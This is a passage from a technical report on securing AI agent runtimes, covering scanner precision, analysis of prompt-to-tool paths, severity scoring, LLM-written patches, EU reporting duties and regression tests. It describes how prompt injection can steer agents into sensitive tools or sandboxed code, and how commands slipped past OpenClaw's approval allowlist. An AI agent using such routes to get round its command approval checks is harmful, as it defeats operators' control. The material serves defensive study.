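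The benchmark contains only vulnerable files, so it gives little information about false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran ClawAudit on the June 2026 repository to estimate them. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings in production code and CodeQL produced 3,756. Checking the CodeQL findings alone would take about 313 hours at five minutes each.

One reviewer examined 25 findings from each tool, spread across the rules that had fired. Only 3 of the 25 were real for each tool, a precision of 12%. A finding counted as real if the code fit the pattern that the rule describes, so a real finding is not necessarily exploitable.

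With so few findings, the true precision could be very different. Even in a simple random sample, 3 out of 25 would be compatible with a precision anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The sample also probably overstates precision, because it was spread across rules and so gave the rules that fire most often less weight than they have in the full list. Those rules, including a broad one for `path.join`, had no real findings in the sample. All six real findings came from narrow rules, such as one for error messages that include internal details and one for a sandbox that is off by default.

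False alarms had two main causes. Many rules classify a variable as attacker-controlled based on its name, but a variable called `input` may hold a trusted setting. The rules also check for a safeguard only within one function, but in OpenClaw the safeguard is often in another module.

Given these figures, a release gate is better served by a small set of narrow rules whose findings developers will keep reading. The broad rules are better suited to an occasional audit, when someone has set aside time to check false alarms. Combining the broad rules with taint tracking might help, because a finding about `path.join` matters much more if the file name comes from a tool call.

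### Variant analysis

A developer who forgot a check in one tool may have forgotten it in others. Variant analysis uses a known vulnerability to find similar ones, and GitHub describes it as one of CodeQL's main purposes. The sender-name flaw that OpenClaw's Telegram and Nextcloud Talk adapters shared would have been a good case for it. After fixing one adapter, the maintainers could have searched for every other place that compares a sender's name with a list.

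For `createNote`, the maintainers would first run the new query on the code from before and after the fix. It must report the flaw in the old code and should report nothing in the corrected code. They would then widen the query by adding other file operations, such as `appendFile`, `rename` and `copyFile`, as sinks and other tool arguments as sources. Each new result is either a similar flaw or a safe case that the query needs to exclude. GitHub can also run one query across many repositories, which helps if the tool servers have their own.

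Choosing how broad to make a query is hard. Two of ClawAudit's queries for command execution were too specific to the bugs they were based on, which is partly why CodeQL's recall on command injection fell from 90% of 20 earlier advisories to 60% of 10 later ones. The `path.join` rule, by contrast, is too broad. Maintainers can start with a narrow query, widen it in steps and review the new results after each change, stopping once the false alarms outweigh the flaws found.

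Writing queries takes skill that many small projects lack. Zhang and colleagues propose having a language model draft a rule from an advisory, the vulnerable code and its fix, with a person reviewing the draft. A query finds only sibling vulnerabilities with similar code. Tests can cover siblings that break the same security property through different code.

### Prompts, tools and agents in one analysis

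Some newer tools are designed for agents from the start. In Python frameworks, developers mark a function as a tool with a short label above it. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that recognizes 12 forms of this label and treats the function's parameters as sources. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for ordinary functions. If the scanner detects a sanitizer, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20. This lowers a tool finding to 0.18, so the scanner hides it, as it does any finding below 0.30.

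Its list of sanitizers includes `isinstance`, which checks only a value's type. The results could therefore omit a path traversal flaw because the code checks that the file name is text, even though a hostile file name is also text.

Zhang, Nian and Zhao report that Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in a benchmark they built themselves, with 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10, with no false alarms. Semgrep found only 1 of the 22 flaws that were exposed credentials or unsafe MCP configurations, but 9 of the other 20, so the gap between the tools is smaller in code analysis than it is overall. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function and uses simple text patterns for JavaScript and TypeScript, which makes it a poor fit for OpenClaw.

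AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues also use to generate agent inventories, traces how whole agents influence one another. Its graph uses separate sets of connections to show which components belong together, which agent can call a tool or hand work to another agent, and where information can go. If one agent writes to a shared memory and another reads from it, the graph connects them even if neither calls the other, which an ordinary call graph would not do.

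To find risky tools, AgentFlow searches the graph for paths where text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's data can enter the tool's arguments. It found 4,357 such paths in 238 of 5,399 open-source Python programs (4.4%). In 129 of the 238 programs, the tool could send data to the outside, in 74 it could access files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code. Some programs fell into more than one of these groups.

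The manual check confirmed 73 of 100 sampled reports, but one program can have dozens of reports, so the share of the 238 programs that are vulnerable may not be 73%. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per program, partly because the graph leaves out most ordinary statements. Because of this omission, the analysis cannot show whether a tool's own code checks a file path, and Wang and colleagues suggest combining it with conventional analysis for that.

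The same approach can reveal other faults. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which an agent could repeat a costly or irreversible action without an effective limit.

Developers often intend a prompt to reach a powerful tool, so the safeguards along the path matter as much as the path itself. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that run the same command function. The first passes on the model's argument, the second overwrites it with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted commands. A search for the command function alone would not distinguish between them. For each sensitive operation, Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, builds a small graph showing where the operation's data may come from and any visible safeguard.

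In 67 agent repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations. It traced a possible source for 41.15% of them, including 84.14% of file writes but only 11.28% of calls to external tools. It found a possible safeguard for 12.88% of all the operations. The analysis stays close to each operation and misses safeguards elsewhere in the program, so some of the others may also be protected.

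Cui then reproduced 22 of the behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 were not judged vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on their use. These cases were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate an overall rate of false alarms, but they show that the presence of a dangerous operation is weak evidence of a vulnerability.

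Cui also compared the full graph with simpler versions on nine cases. The full graph kept 91.1% of the relevant context, compared with 20.0% for the operation alone and 40.0% for a version with only its structure and effect. The simpler versions leave out sources and safeguards by design, so they were bound to score lower. The full graph also showed all five known safeguards in these cases, but as with `resolveInside`, finding a safeguard in the code does not establish that it works.

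## Triage, patching and release of the fix

Scanners and code analysis find possible flaws, but users are safer only once they are running a repaired version. Triage means deciding which findings are real, how urgent each one is and who should deal with it. Maintainers often start from published scores, which aren't specific to any particular agent runtime.

### Confirming a finding and judging exposure

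Suppose govulncheck has reported the flaw in `example.com/archive`, the invented library that the Go dispatcher's `unpack` tool uses. Version 1.4.2 fixes it. The maintainers first check that their release contains an older version, since a developer's machine may have a different one. An image scanner may have reported the same flaw under another identifier, so they also merge any duplicate reports.

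They then need to know who can supply the archive. If the agent unpacks email attachments, anyone with the user's address can send one. If it unpacks only files the operator puts in a certain folder, an attacker first needs access to that folder. The affected process's permissions matter too. A compromised single-task sandbox may expose only that task's files, whereas a compromised process that holds credentials could expose every connected account.

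Who should fix a problem depends on which layer it is in. The runtime's maintainers handle its own code, the bundled libraries and the image, but only the operator can close a port that is open in a particular installation.

The deadline for the fix should depend on the exposure, and a temporary measure should cover the time until then. Here, operators could deny `unpack` in the tool policy until they have installed the update.

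### Severity scores

CVE-2026-5752, a flaw in Terrarium, shows how a severity score can mislead. The Hacker News (2026) describes Terrarium as an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere that runs untrusted Python code from users or a language model in a Docker container. The flaw lets this code break out of the sandbox and run commands as root within the container.

A CVSS base score combines exploitability and impact. Exploitability depends on where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, what rights it requires and whether another person has to do something. Impact covers harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, CVSS 3.1 adds the two numbers, multiplies the sum by 1.08, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. With the ratings in GCVE's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), the calculation is

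1.08 × (2.515 + 6.048) ≈ 9.25, rounded up to 9.3

The first number, exploitability, is fairly low because the record classifies the attack as local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run something on the machine. But a sandbox is meant to run other people's code, and if an agent reads a hostile web page and then passes code to Terrarium, the attacker can be anywhere. Classifying the flaw as a network attack would raise exploitability to 3.887 and the score to the maximum of 10.

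The same problem affects flaws in ordinary libraries. A memory error in a document reader often scores 7.8, on the assumption that a person has to open the hostile file. An agent may open every attachment that arrives. If the flaw is rated as a network attack that needs no user interaction, its score rises to 9.8, which moves it from high to critical. CVSS lets operators adjust a score to their own environment, but scanners normally show the base score. The adjustment can also lower the score, for example if the reader runs in a sandbox without credentials or network access.

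### Likelihood scores and known attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, which CVSS does not. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes updated scores daily, using a statistical model trained on recorded attacks. On 20 September 2026, the Terrarium flaw had an EPSS score of 0.209%, higher than only about 11% of scored vulnerabilities, even though it would be near the top of a list sorted by severity.

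Low probabilities add up across a long list. If a runtime had 50 such flaws and attacks on them were independent, the probability that someone, somewhere, would try to exploit at least one within 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.00209)^50 ≈ 10%

EPSS probably underestimates some risks to agent runtimes. It depends on sensors and security companies recognizing attacks, but a prompt injection arrives as ordinary text and the resulting tool call can look like normal work. EPSS also covers only flaws with CVE numbers, so it cannot rank an advisory without one.

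The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists a CVE once there is reliable evidence of an attack. A team that patches only after a listing is therefore responding to attacks that have already happened. A listing is a good reason to patch immediately, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers from the US standards agency NIST and two universities, examined CVEs that CISA listed within 90 days of publication. The median delay between publication and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and CISA listed 24–30% of these CVEs on or before the day of publication.

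CISA makes its own assessment of new CVEs. About an hour and a half after the Terrarium record appeared, it reported no known exploitation, judged that the attack could not be automated, and rated the technical impact as total. The judgment about automation may be wrong for some agents, since an attacker could send the same hostile document to thousands of them.

### VEX and the work of writing it

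Everyone who scans the same runtime gets much the same findings, so it makes sense for its maintainers to publish their conclusions. They can do this with Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), where the usual statuses for a vulnerability are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A publisher who chooses "not affected" should give a reason, for example that the build leaves out the vulnerable code or that an attacker cannot control the input to that code.

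Here is part of a CycloneDX file about an invented flaw in `example-argsplit`, the command-line library from the earlier SBOM:

```json
{
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "id": "CVE-2026-0000",
    "analysis": {
      "state": "not_affected",
      "justification": "code_not_reachable",
      "detail": "The runtime never calls the affected function."
    },
    "affects": [{ "ref": "pkg:npm/example-runtime@1.8.0" }]
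  }]
}
```

A scanner that reads this file can hide the finding. The statement applies only to version 1.8.0. The maintainers have to check again before the next release because a new tool might call the function.

"Code not reachable" is rarely a safe justification for marking a sandbox image "not affected" by a vulnerability. The runtime may never start a particular image converter, but the agent can run any program its policy permits, and a skill may include instructions to use that converter. Removing the converter from the sandbox image would be a better justification.

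VEX files are written mainly by the publisher of each product, because a library's maintainers don't know how every program uses their code, and most users don't know the program well enough to judge whether a flaw affects it. Large companies can pay for this work. Red Hat, for instance, has published a VEX file for the Terrarium flaw with a status of "not affected", but it covers only Red Hat's own products.

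A small open-source project may have nobody to assess its scanner alerts. OpenClaw had 161 alerts in the CAPE study. At the costs measured in VEX-Bench, a language model could assess all of them for roughly $100 to $175. But even the model with the higher recall missed about one in eight affected projects. A mistaken "not affected" hides a real flaw from everyone whose scanner uses the VEX file, so a person still has to review the model's drafts, which probably costs far more than generating them.

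### Patches written by language models

Language models can write fixes for flaws in the runtime's own code, but they have more trouble with flaws that involve a language model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found 41 in which a model had to take part in the attack, for example by writing a harmful database query or choosing a tool. It compared these with 75 other flaws in software that uses language models.

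Ma and colleagues tested five repair programs with four models each, although two of the programs could handle only Python projects. A patch succeeded if the software built, the patch blocked the original attack and its variants, and legitimate functions still worked. The average success rate was 25.8% for flaws that involved a model and 36.6% for the others. The odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower for flaws that involved a model, or about 22% lower after controlling for all the other factors the study considered. Ma and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 22% estimate.

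The reported 15.5-point gap between flaws that involve a model and conventional software flaws is a much weaker comparison. The figure matches the average of seven published benchmark scores, six of which come from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues that mostly concern ordinary bugs. By contrast, the 10.8-point difference comes from running the same programs and models on both groups.

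The seven cases in which a model chooses a tool or supplies its arguments are the most relevant to agent runtimes. By the published counts, about 10% of repair attempts on these cases succeeded, compared with 34% for flaws in which the software executes model-generated code. Those code-execution flaws often have an obvious dangerous function call to fix, while making a tool call safe requires deciding which actions the agent should still be able to take.

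Of 571 failed repair attempts, 219 left the program working but vulnerable to at least one attack, and 120 blocked the attacks but broke a legitimate function. In one case, LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, allowed a model's database query to create files. A repair program blocked queries containing certain words, including harmless queries with "attach" in a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's own permission system to deny the dangerous operation.

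Including GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, lowers the average, which would otherwise be about 31%. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 flaws (54%).

A patch can also introduce a new vulnerability. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) studied this on more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues, where the task was to fix an ordinary bug. They ran three code analysis tools on each patch and manually checked findings in files where at least two tools reported a new problem. Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' patches for the same issues. A later revision added a newer model, GPT-5.4 nano, which introduced 3 vulnerabilities on a smaller set of 2,294 issues, compared with 2 for developers. All four agent programs in the study also introduced vulnerabilities. OpenHands introduced the most, with 44, but 35 of these came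 from three issues.

The true numbers may be higher for every group, because the method discards anything that only one tool reports. Patches that affected many files were more often vulnerable, and most of Llama's vulnerable patches came from bug reports that lacked code examples, the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. Maintainers can therefore reduce the risk by giving the model a precise report and keeping the change small.

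More recent systems have done better in practice. Lbath and colleagues cite Google's CodeMender, which had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and a repair service that OpenAI runs for selected partners, where 0.53% of fixes were later rolled back. The rollback rate may understate the error rate, because developers usually roll back a patch when it breaks something and may not notice one that leaves part of the vulnerability in place.

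### From the merged fix to a running instance

Once the maintainers merge the fix, they rebuild the container image, check that the build did not reuse an old layer from the cache, and scan the image again. They then publish it under a new version number with an advisory, which should describe the possible harm and any temporary mitigations.

The release and the advisory should appear at about the same time. In an open-source project, the corrected code is public as soon as the maintainers merge it, and an attacker can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. If the advisory comes weeks later, as it did for the OpenHands flaw, attackers have time to act before users are warned.

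Publishing a new image does not change containers that are already running. The operator has to replace each one with a container started from the new image. An agent may be in the middle of a task, so the operator can first stop sending it new tasks and give current ones a limited time to finish. Afterwards, the operator should check the image hash of every running container, since an old one can stay in service unnoticed.

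An update does not undo an earlier attack. If the flaw could have exposed credentials, the operator has to replace them. Saved memory and skills also need checking, because the repaired runtime will load whatever an attacker left there.

### Faster patching and its costs

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Only 2.4–2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so AI's contribution is unknown.

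Repair times have changed much less. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software vendors, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it was based on only 28 fixed cases. These figures exclude unfixed flaws and come from a programme with a 120-day deadline. They may not apply to small projects that receive many reports at once. In the bulk programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only 5–26% of the reports.

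The delay before an attack also shows no clear change. KEV listings have not come noticeably sooner, and public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days in earlier years. However, the security company Mandiant found that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. It estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Most of this decline happened before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

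Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the stable times. Defenders may have handled more flaws at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that show up in the catalogues. In demonstrations, models have built working attacks from public fixes within hours, so the current delay may not last. Many organizations are also slow to install fixes. Verizon reports that organizations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

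Hurried updates can cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a week of outages in November. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed one at the National Security Agency on patches for the programming language PHP, after which some systems did not restart as expected. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not explain what the fix was for. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected. The evidence that hurried security patching was a cause is therefore mainly Clayton's account of a single outage.

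Operators can make fast patching less risky by updating a few instances first, running a normal task on each and then continuing with the rest. If the new version fails, they can return to the old image with the vulnerable tool disabled. Automatic updates also save time. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates repaired half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. In another, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their libraries, and 3% of the updates broke the build.

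### When the maintainers stop

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors coordinate disclosure of flaws, notified Cohere of the Terrarium flaw on 19 February 2026 and published a notice 61 days later. An early report, Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution*, stated that CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate a patch.

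That was out of date within days. According to the revised version of CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), Cohere released a patch as version 1.0.1, archived the project and planned no further fixes. However, the CVE record lists 1.0.1 as affected, so a scanner could flag the patched version.

Version 1.0.1 gives users time to move to another sandbox but does not make Terrarium safe in the long term. If someone finds another flaw, there may be no fix and perhaps no advisory. Flaws will also appear in the software Terrarium depends on, such as Node.js. Anyone who keeps using Terrarium will have to maintain it themselves, which includes updating and testing those components.

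For users who cannot upgrade, CERT/CC recommends restricting who can submit code, monitoring the container and separating it from other services on the network. These measures limit the damage without removing the flaw. CERT/CC also suggests a web application firewall, but this filters incoming web traffic and would probably help little if the agent writes the harmful code itself and passes it to Terrarium over an internal connection.

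### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Some of this work is becoming a legal duty for manufacturers of products sold in the EU. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and the requirements on SBOMs and fixes apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (ENISA, 2026) explains that one submission reaches both the responsible national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting website was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

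| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market, but the 2027 requirements apply to older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

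From December 2027, the SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies. That minimum would leave out most of a typical runtime's libraries, so an SBOM could satisfy the law and still be of little use for matching advisories. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", but the law gives no number of days. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features, which should make quick updates less risky because less of the program changes at once. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the flaw, but it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing earlier would be too dangerous.

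The support period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later.

Open-source projects have lighter duties. The law defines "stewards" as organizations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. They must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent they take part in development, but do not face fines. Small companies must also report, but are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

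A company that sells a product containing an open-source runtime is also responsible for the runtime's vulnerabilities. It must report a flaw to the runtime's maintainers and share any fix it develops. If the maintainers have stopped work, as with Terrarium, the company still has to repair the flaw in its own product.

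## Incomplete fixes and adversarial regression tests

An incomplete fix stops the reported attack, but another input or code path can still violate the same security property. Users who install such a fix on the day it comes out are therefore still vulnerable. The OpenHands fix may be an example, because it apparently left the Apptainer launcher unchanged.

An adversarial regression test can detect an incomplete fix, which version matching cannot. It is a permanent automated test that runs the reported attack and variants of it after every code change, to check whether any of them breaks the security property.

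### How often fixes fall short

In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) collected 25,113 CVEs whose records link to patches in open-source projects. They examined each of the 1,646 CVEs that link to more than one patch to find out why. About half (830) needed several patches because the flaw existed in more than one branch or project. In 641 cases, an earlier patch had left the vulnerability at least partly open, and in 119 a patch had introduced a new bug. Some CVEs belong to more than one group.

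About 2.6% of the CVEs with patches (641 of 25,113) had an incomplete fix. The true share is probably higher, because this count includes a follow-up patch only if it appears in the same CVE record. If the maintainers give the remaining flaw its own CVE number or repair it without an announcement, the first fix looks complete. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate that 12% of all security fixes are incomplete.

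One of the incomplete fixes was in XFS, a Linux file system that read a number from disk without checking its size. The first patch added an upper limit. But XFS stored the number in a variable that could hold negative values, so a very large number could turn negative and pass the check. A second patch changed the variable's type 18 days later.

Another Linux patch had the opposite fault. It was meant to make the kernel reject network devices with illegal names, but its developer misread the result of the name check, so the kernel rejected most legal names as well. A test that only replayed the attack would have passed. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, its author was almost always a founder, core developer or early collaborator, so experience does little to prevent these mistakes.

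The researchers also tested whether machine-learning models could recognize an incomplete fix from the patched code. They trained seven models on ordinary vulnerabilities, then tested them on code from before and after the final patch. None reached 50% accuracy. Labelling every sample "vulnerable" would have scored 57%, since 738 of the 1,294 samples were. The models often gave the same label to the original, partly repaired and fully repaired versions of a function. The researchers left out large language models, whose training data might have included the fixes, so the result is little evidence of how those models would perform.

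Tools that search for copies of vulnerable code did somewhat better. Given the first patch for a flaw that existed in several places, the better of two tools found 52% of the remaining places, compared with 90% in an earlier test on general code copies.

Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the causes of 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel, which cover 52 CVEs. They found the fixes by searching 17 databases and bug trackers for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the sample can't show how often fixes are incomplete. Some developers had treated the symptom of a crash without finding its cause. Others understood the cause but overlooked similar code, as in a fix that covered several file systems but omitted tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. In the remaining cases, the patch contained a new mistake. For example, one developer initialized the same field twice and left the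 neighbouring field uninitialized, and nobody noticed for 1,564 days.

Most of the kernel fixes took 50 to 200 days to correct. In the larger study, 336 of the 518 incomplete fixes with a known interval received their last patch within a day of the first, and only 37 took more than 30 days. The difference probably comes from the samples. A developer who notices a mistake the same day adds a patch to the existing record, while a mistake discovered months later tends to get its own CVE.

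Liu and colleagues then searched the patches for 1,615 kernel CVEs to find repairs that developers had applied to many similar modules, and looked for modules that lacked them. They found two more incomplete fixes. In one, developers had repaired the memory-mapping code for 12 processor types in 2017, but those who added support for another type in 2018 reused existing code without the repair. Reviewers of the original fix could not have caught this, but a permanent test that runs on every supported processor type might have.

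### OpenClaw's command allowlist

OpenClaw's advisories on its command allowlist show how one mistaken assumption can persist through many fixes. An operator can name programs that run without approval if they only process text passed to them and open no files. The permission check uses the command's text to decide whether it meets this condition, but the shell and the program may interpret that text differently. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw enforces trust separately at each place in the code, so fixing one place does not necessarily protect the others.

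Shells replace certain patterns and variables with other text before they run a command. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026), OpenClaw checked the command's text as it was before this replacement, so a word that looked harmless could then become the name of a private file. The default settings did not expose the flaw because they run commands in the sandbox. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) describes the same mistake in commands that OpenClaw sends to a paired machine.

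Another group of flaws came from how the check handled program options. It missed values attached directly to a short option, which could let a command write files (OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026)). One permitted program also had an option that starts a second program (GitLab's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026)). Denying that option was not enough, because the check looked for its exact spelling and the program also accepts abbreviations. According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), the underlying fault was accepting unknown options instead of rejecting them.

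OpenClaw also applied loose general rules to any program that an operator had permitted but that had no rules of its own. These general rules could let a language interpreter run code supplied in the command (GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026)). The maintainers removed them and now require an explicit profile for each program, according to PT Security's *PT-2026-25445*.

The check must also confirm that a permitted name leads to the intended program. OpenClaw originally trusted the folders in the system's search path, where another program with the same name might come first. The fix described in PT Security's *PT-2026-25479* stops trusting those folders and runs each program by its full path. But some folders on OpenClaw's own default list were still writable, so someone could replace a permitted program there (OSV's *GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2* (2026)).

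A wrapper is a program that starts another program, perhaps after changing its settings. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) describes a wrapper that the check and the runtime interpreted differently. Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory* reports a later flaw in which the check overlooked side effects of the wrapper itself.

| What the check misjudged | Fixed in | Related flaw fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the shell expands | 2026.2.14 | 2026.5.18 |
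| Options of permitted programs | 2026.2.19 | 2026.2.23 |
| Folders containing permitted programs | 2026.2.22 | 2026.2.24 |
| Wrapper commands | 2026.2.23 | 2026.5.26 |

Another flaw, fixed in version 2026.5.12, arose because combined shell options were interpreted differently at approval and at execution (GitLab's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026)). Each of these flaws has its own advisory, so a count like that of Qi and colleagues would not include any of them as incomplete fixes. For an operator who relies on OpenClaw's allowlist, however, they are repeated failures of the same protection.

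Some repairs remove a whole source of disagreement between the check and the command that runs. For example, if the runtime starts a program directly with a fixed list of arguments, no shell can expand them. The program can still interpret its options in ways the check does not account for, so the check should reject every option that is not explicitly allowed.

### From the reported attack to the invariant

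A good regression test starts from an invariant, a security property that must hold on every path through the code. For the `createNote` tool from the section on CodeQL, the invariant is that it never creates or changes a file outside the workspace. "The tool rejects names containing `..`" would be a poor invariant because it describes one possible fix and misses absolute paths.

The maintainers first replay the reported attack on the old version, where it must succeed, and then on the repaired version, where it must fail. If it fails on both, the test does not reproduce the flaw. The maintainers then try other inputs that could break the invariant in the same function.

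The next step is to check sibling paths, which are other functions that reach the same kind of operation. For example, a tool that renames notes also writes to the file system and may have its own path handling. The original fix is a good starting point, since it shows which function now has a check and which neighbouring functions do not. A variant query in CodeQL can find more candidates.

Each run also needs a positive control, a permitted action that must succeed. Without one, a tool that crashes at startup would pass every attack test because it never writes a file. The control should use the same path as the attack and differ only in what makes the attack forbidden.

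Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, builds this into the result of each run, which has three possible verdicts:

| Positive control | Forbidden effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Observed | Violation |
| Succeeds | Not observed | No violation observed |
| Fails | Either | Inconclusive |

The second verdict has a deliberately narrow name because it covers only one probe, one version and one configuration. Another probe might still break the invariant.

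Garware acknowledges that the third verdict can hide a real violation if the attack succeeds while the control fails for an unrelated reason. The rule suits a study that compares versions, where a broken test should not count for or against a fix. For a release, it makes more sense to investigate any forbidden effect, whether or not the control passed.

### A path-confinement suite

This table applies the method to the corrected `createNote`, with a workspace at `/work/project`.

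| File name or situation | Purpose | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary name | Positive control | File created |
| A name in an existing subfolder | Positive control | File created |
| A name with two dots in the middle | Permitted variant | File created |
| A path that leaves a subfolder but stays in the workspace | Permitted variant | File created |
| A path that climbs out of the workspace | Reported attack | Refused |
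| A path that starts from the file system's root | Input variant | Refused |
| A path into the neighbouring folder `/work/project-old` | Input variant | Refused |
| A subfolder that is a link to an outside folder | Input variant | Refused |
| An existing link to an outside file | Input variant | Refused, outside file unchanged |
| A path that climbs out using backslashes | Platform variant | Refused on Windows; on Linux, an oddly named file in the workspace |
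| The reported path, given to the tool that renames notes | Sibling path | Refused |

The two permitted variants catch repairs that block too much. A fix that banned two consecutive dots would stop the reported attack but also block harmless names, much as one of the automated LlamaIndex repairs blocked harmless database queries.

The backslash case has two expected results because a backslash separates folders on Windows but is an ordinary character on Linux. The suite therefore has to run on every system the runtime supports.

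Here is the core of the suite, with one control and the reported attack:

```js
test("notes stay inside the workspace", async () => {
  const base = await fs.mkdtemp(path.join(os.tmpdir(), "notes-"));
  const workspace = path.join(base, "project");
  await fs.mkdir(workspace);
  const token = randomUUID();

  try {
    // Positive control: a permitted write must succeed.
    await runtime.handle(noteCall("ok.txt", token), workspace);
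    const saved = await fs.readFile(path.join(workspace, "ok.txt"), "utf8");
    assert.equal(saved, token);

    // Reported attack: refused, with nothing left outside.
    await assert.rejects(
      runtime.handle(noteCall("../escaped.txt", token), workspace),
      /path outside the workspace/
    );
    assert.deepEqual(await fs.readdir(base), ["project"]);
  } finally {
    await fs.rm(base, { recursive: true, force: true });
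  }
});
```

`noteCall` builds a tool call, and `runtime.handle` stands for the function that receives all tool calls in the real program. The last assertion matters because a tool could write the file and then report an error. The test creates a new folder for each run and deletes it at the end, so a file from an earlier run cannot affect the result.

The corrected `createNote` would pass all the cases in the table that apply to it, but the table doesn't cover the function's remaining gap, between the check and the write. A test can reliably expose this gap by pausing the tool after the check and replacing a subfolder with a link before the write.

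### The second loading path in PraisonAI

Garware's main case is a fix that blocks a replay of the original attack but leaves a related code path open. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, can load extra tools from a code file in the working folder. If an attacker can influence that file, loading it runs the attacker's code. The invariant is that PraisonAI loads tool code from the folder only if the operator has turned the feature on.

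The fix for the first flaw, CVE-2026-40287, added a check for the operator's setting in two places. It missed an equivalent function that loads tools when a template overrides the default tools. That omission later became CVE-2026-44334, and its advisory calls it a bypass of the earlier patch.

Garware placed a harmless code file in the working folder and called each loading function with the feature switched off. The file wrote one marker to show that it had run and another to represent the forbidden effect. As a positive control, Garware switched the feature on and confirmed that both functions loaded the file.

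| PraisonAI version | Original path | Template override path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

A maintainer who replayed only the published attack on 4.6.31 would have concluded that the fix worked. The separate CVE shows that the remaining flaw was a real vulnerability, not just a product of the test setup.

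The first advisory also appears to list the wrong fixed version. It gives 4.5.139, but Garware inspected the packages and found that the check first appears in 4.5.140. Anyone who upgraded to exactly 4.5.139 was still open to the original attack, and a scanner would have reported nothing.

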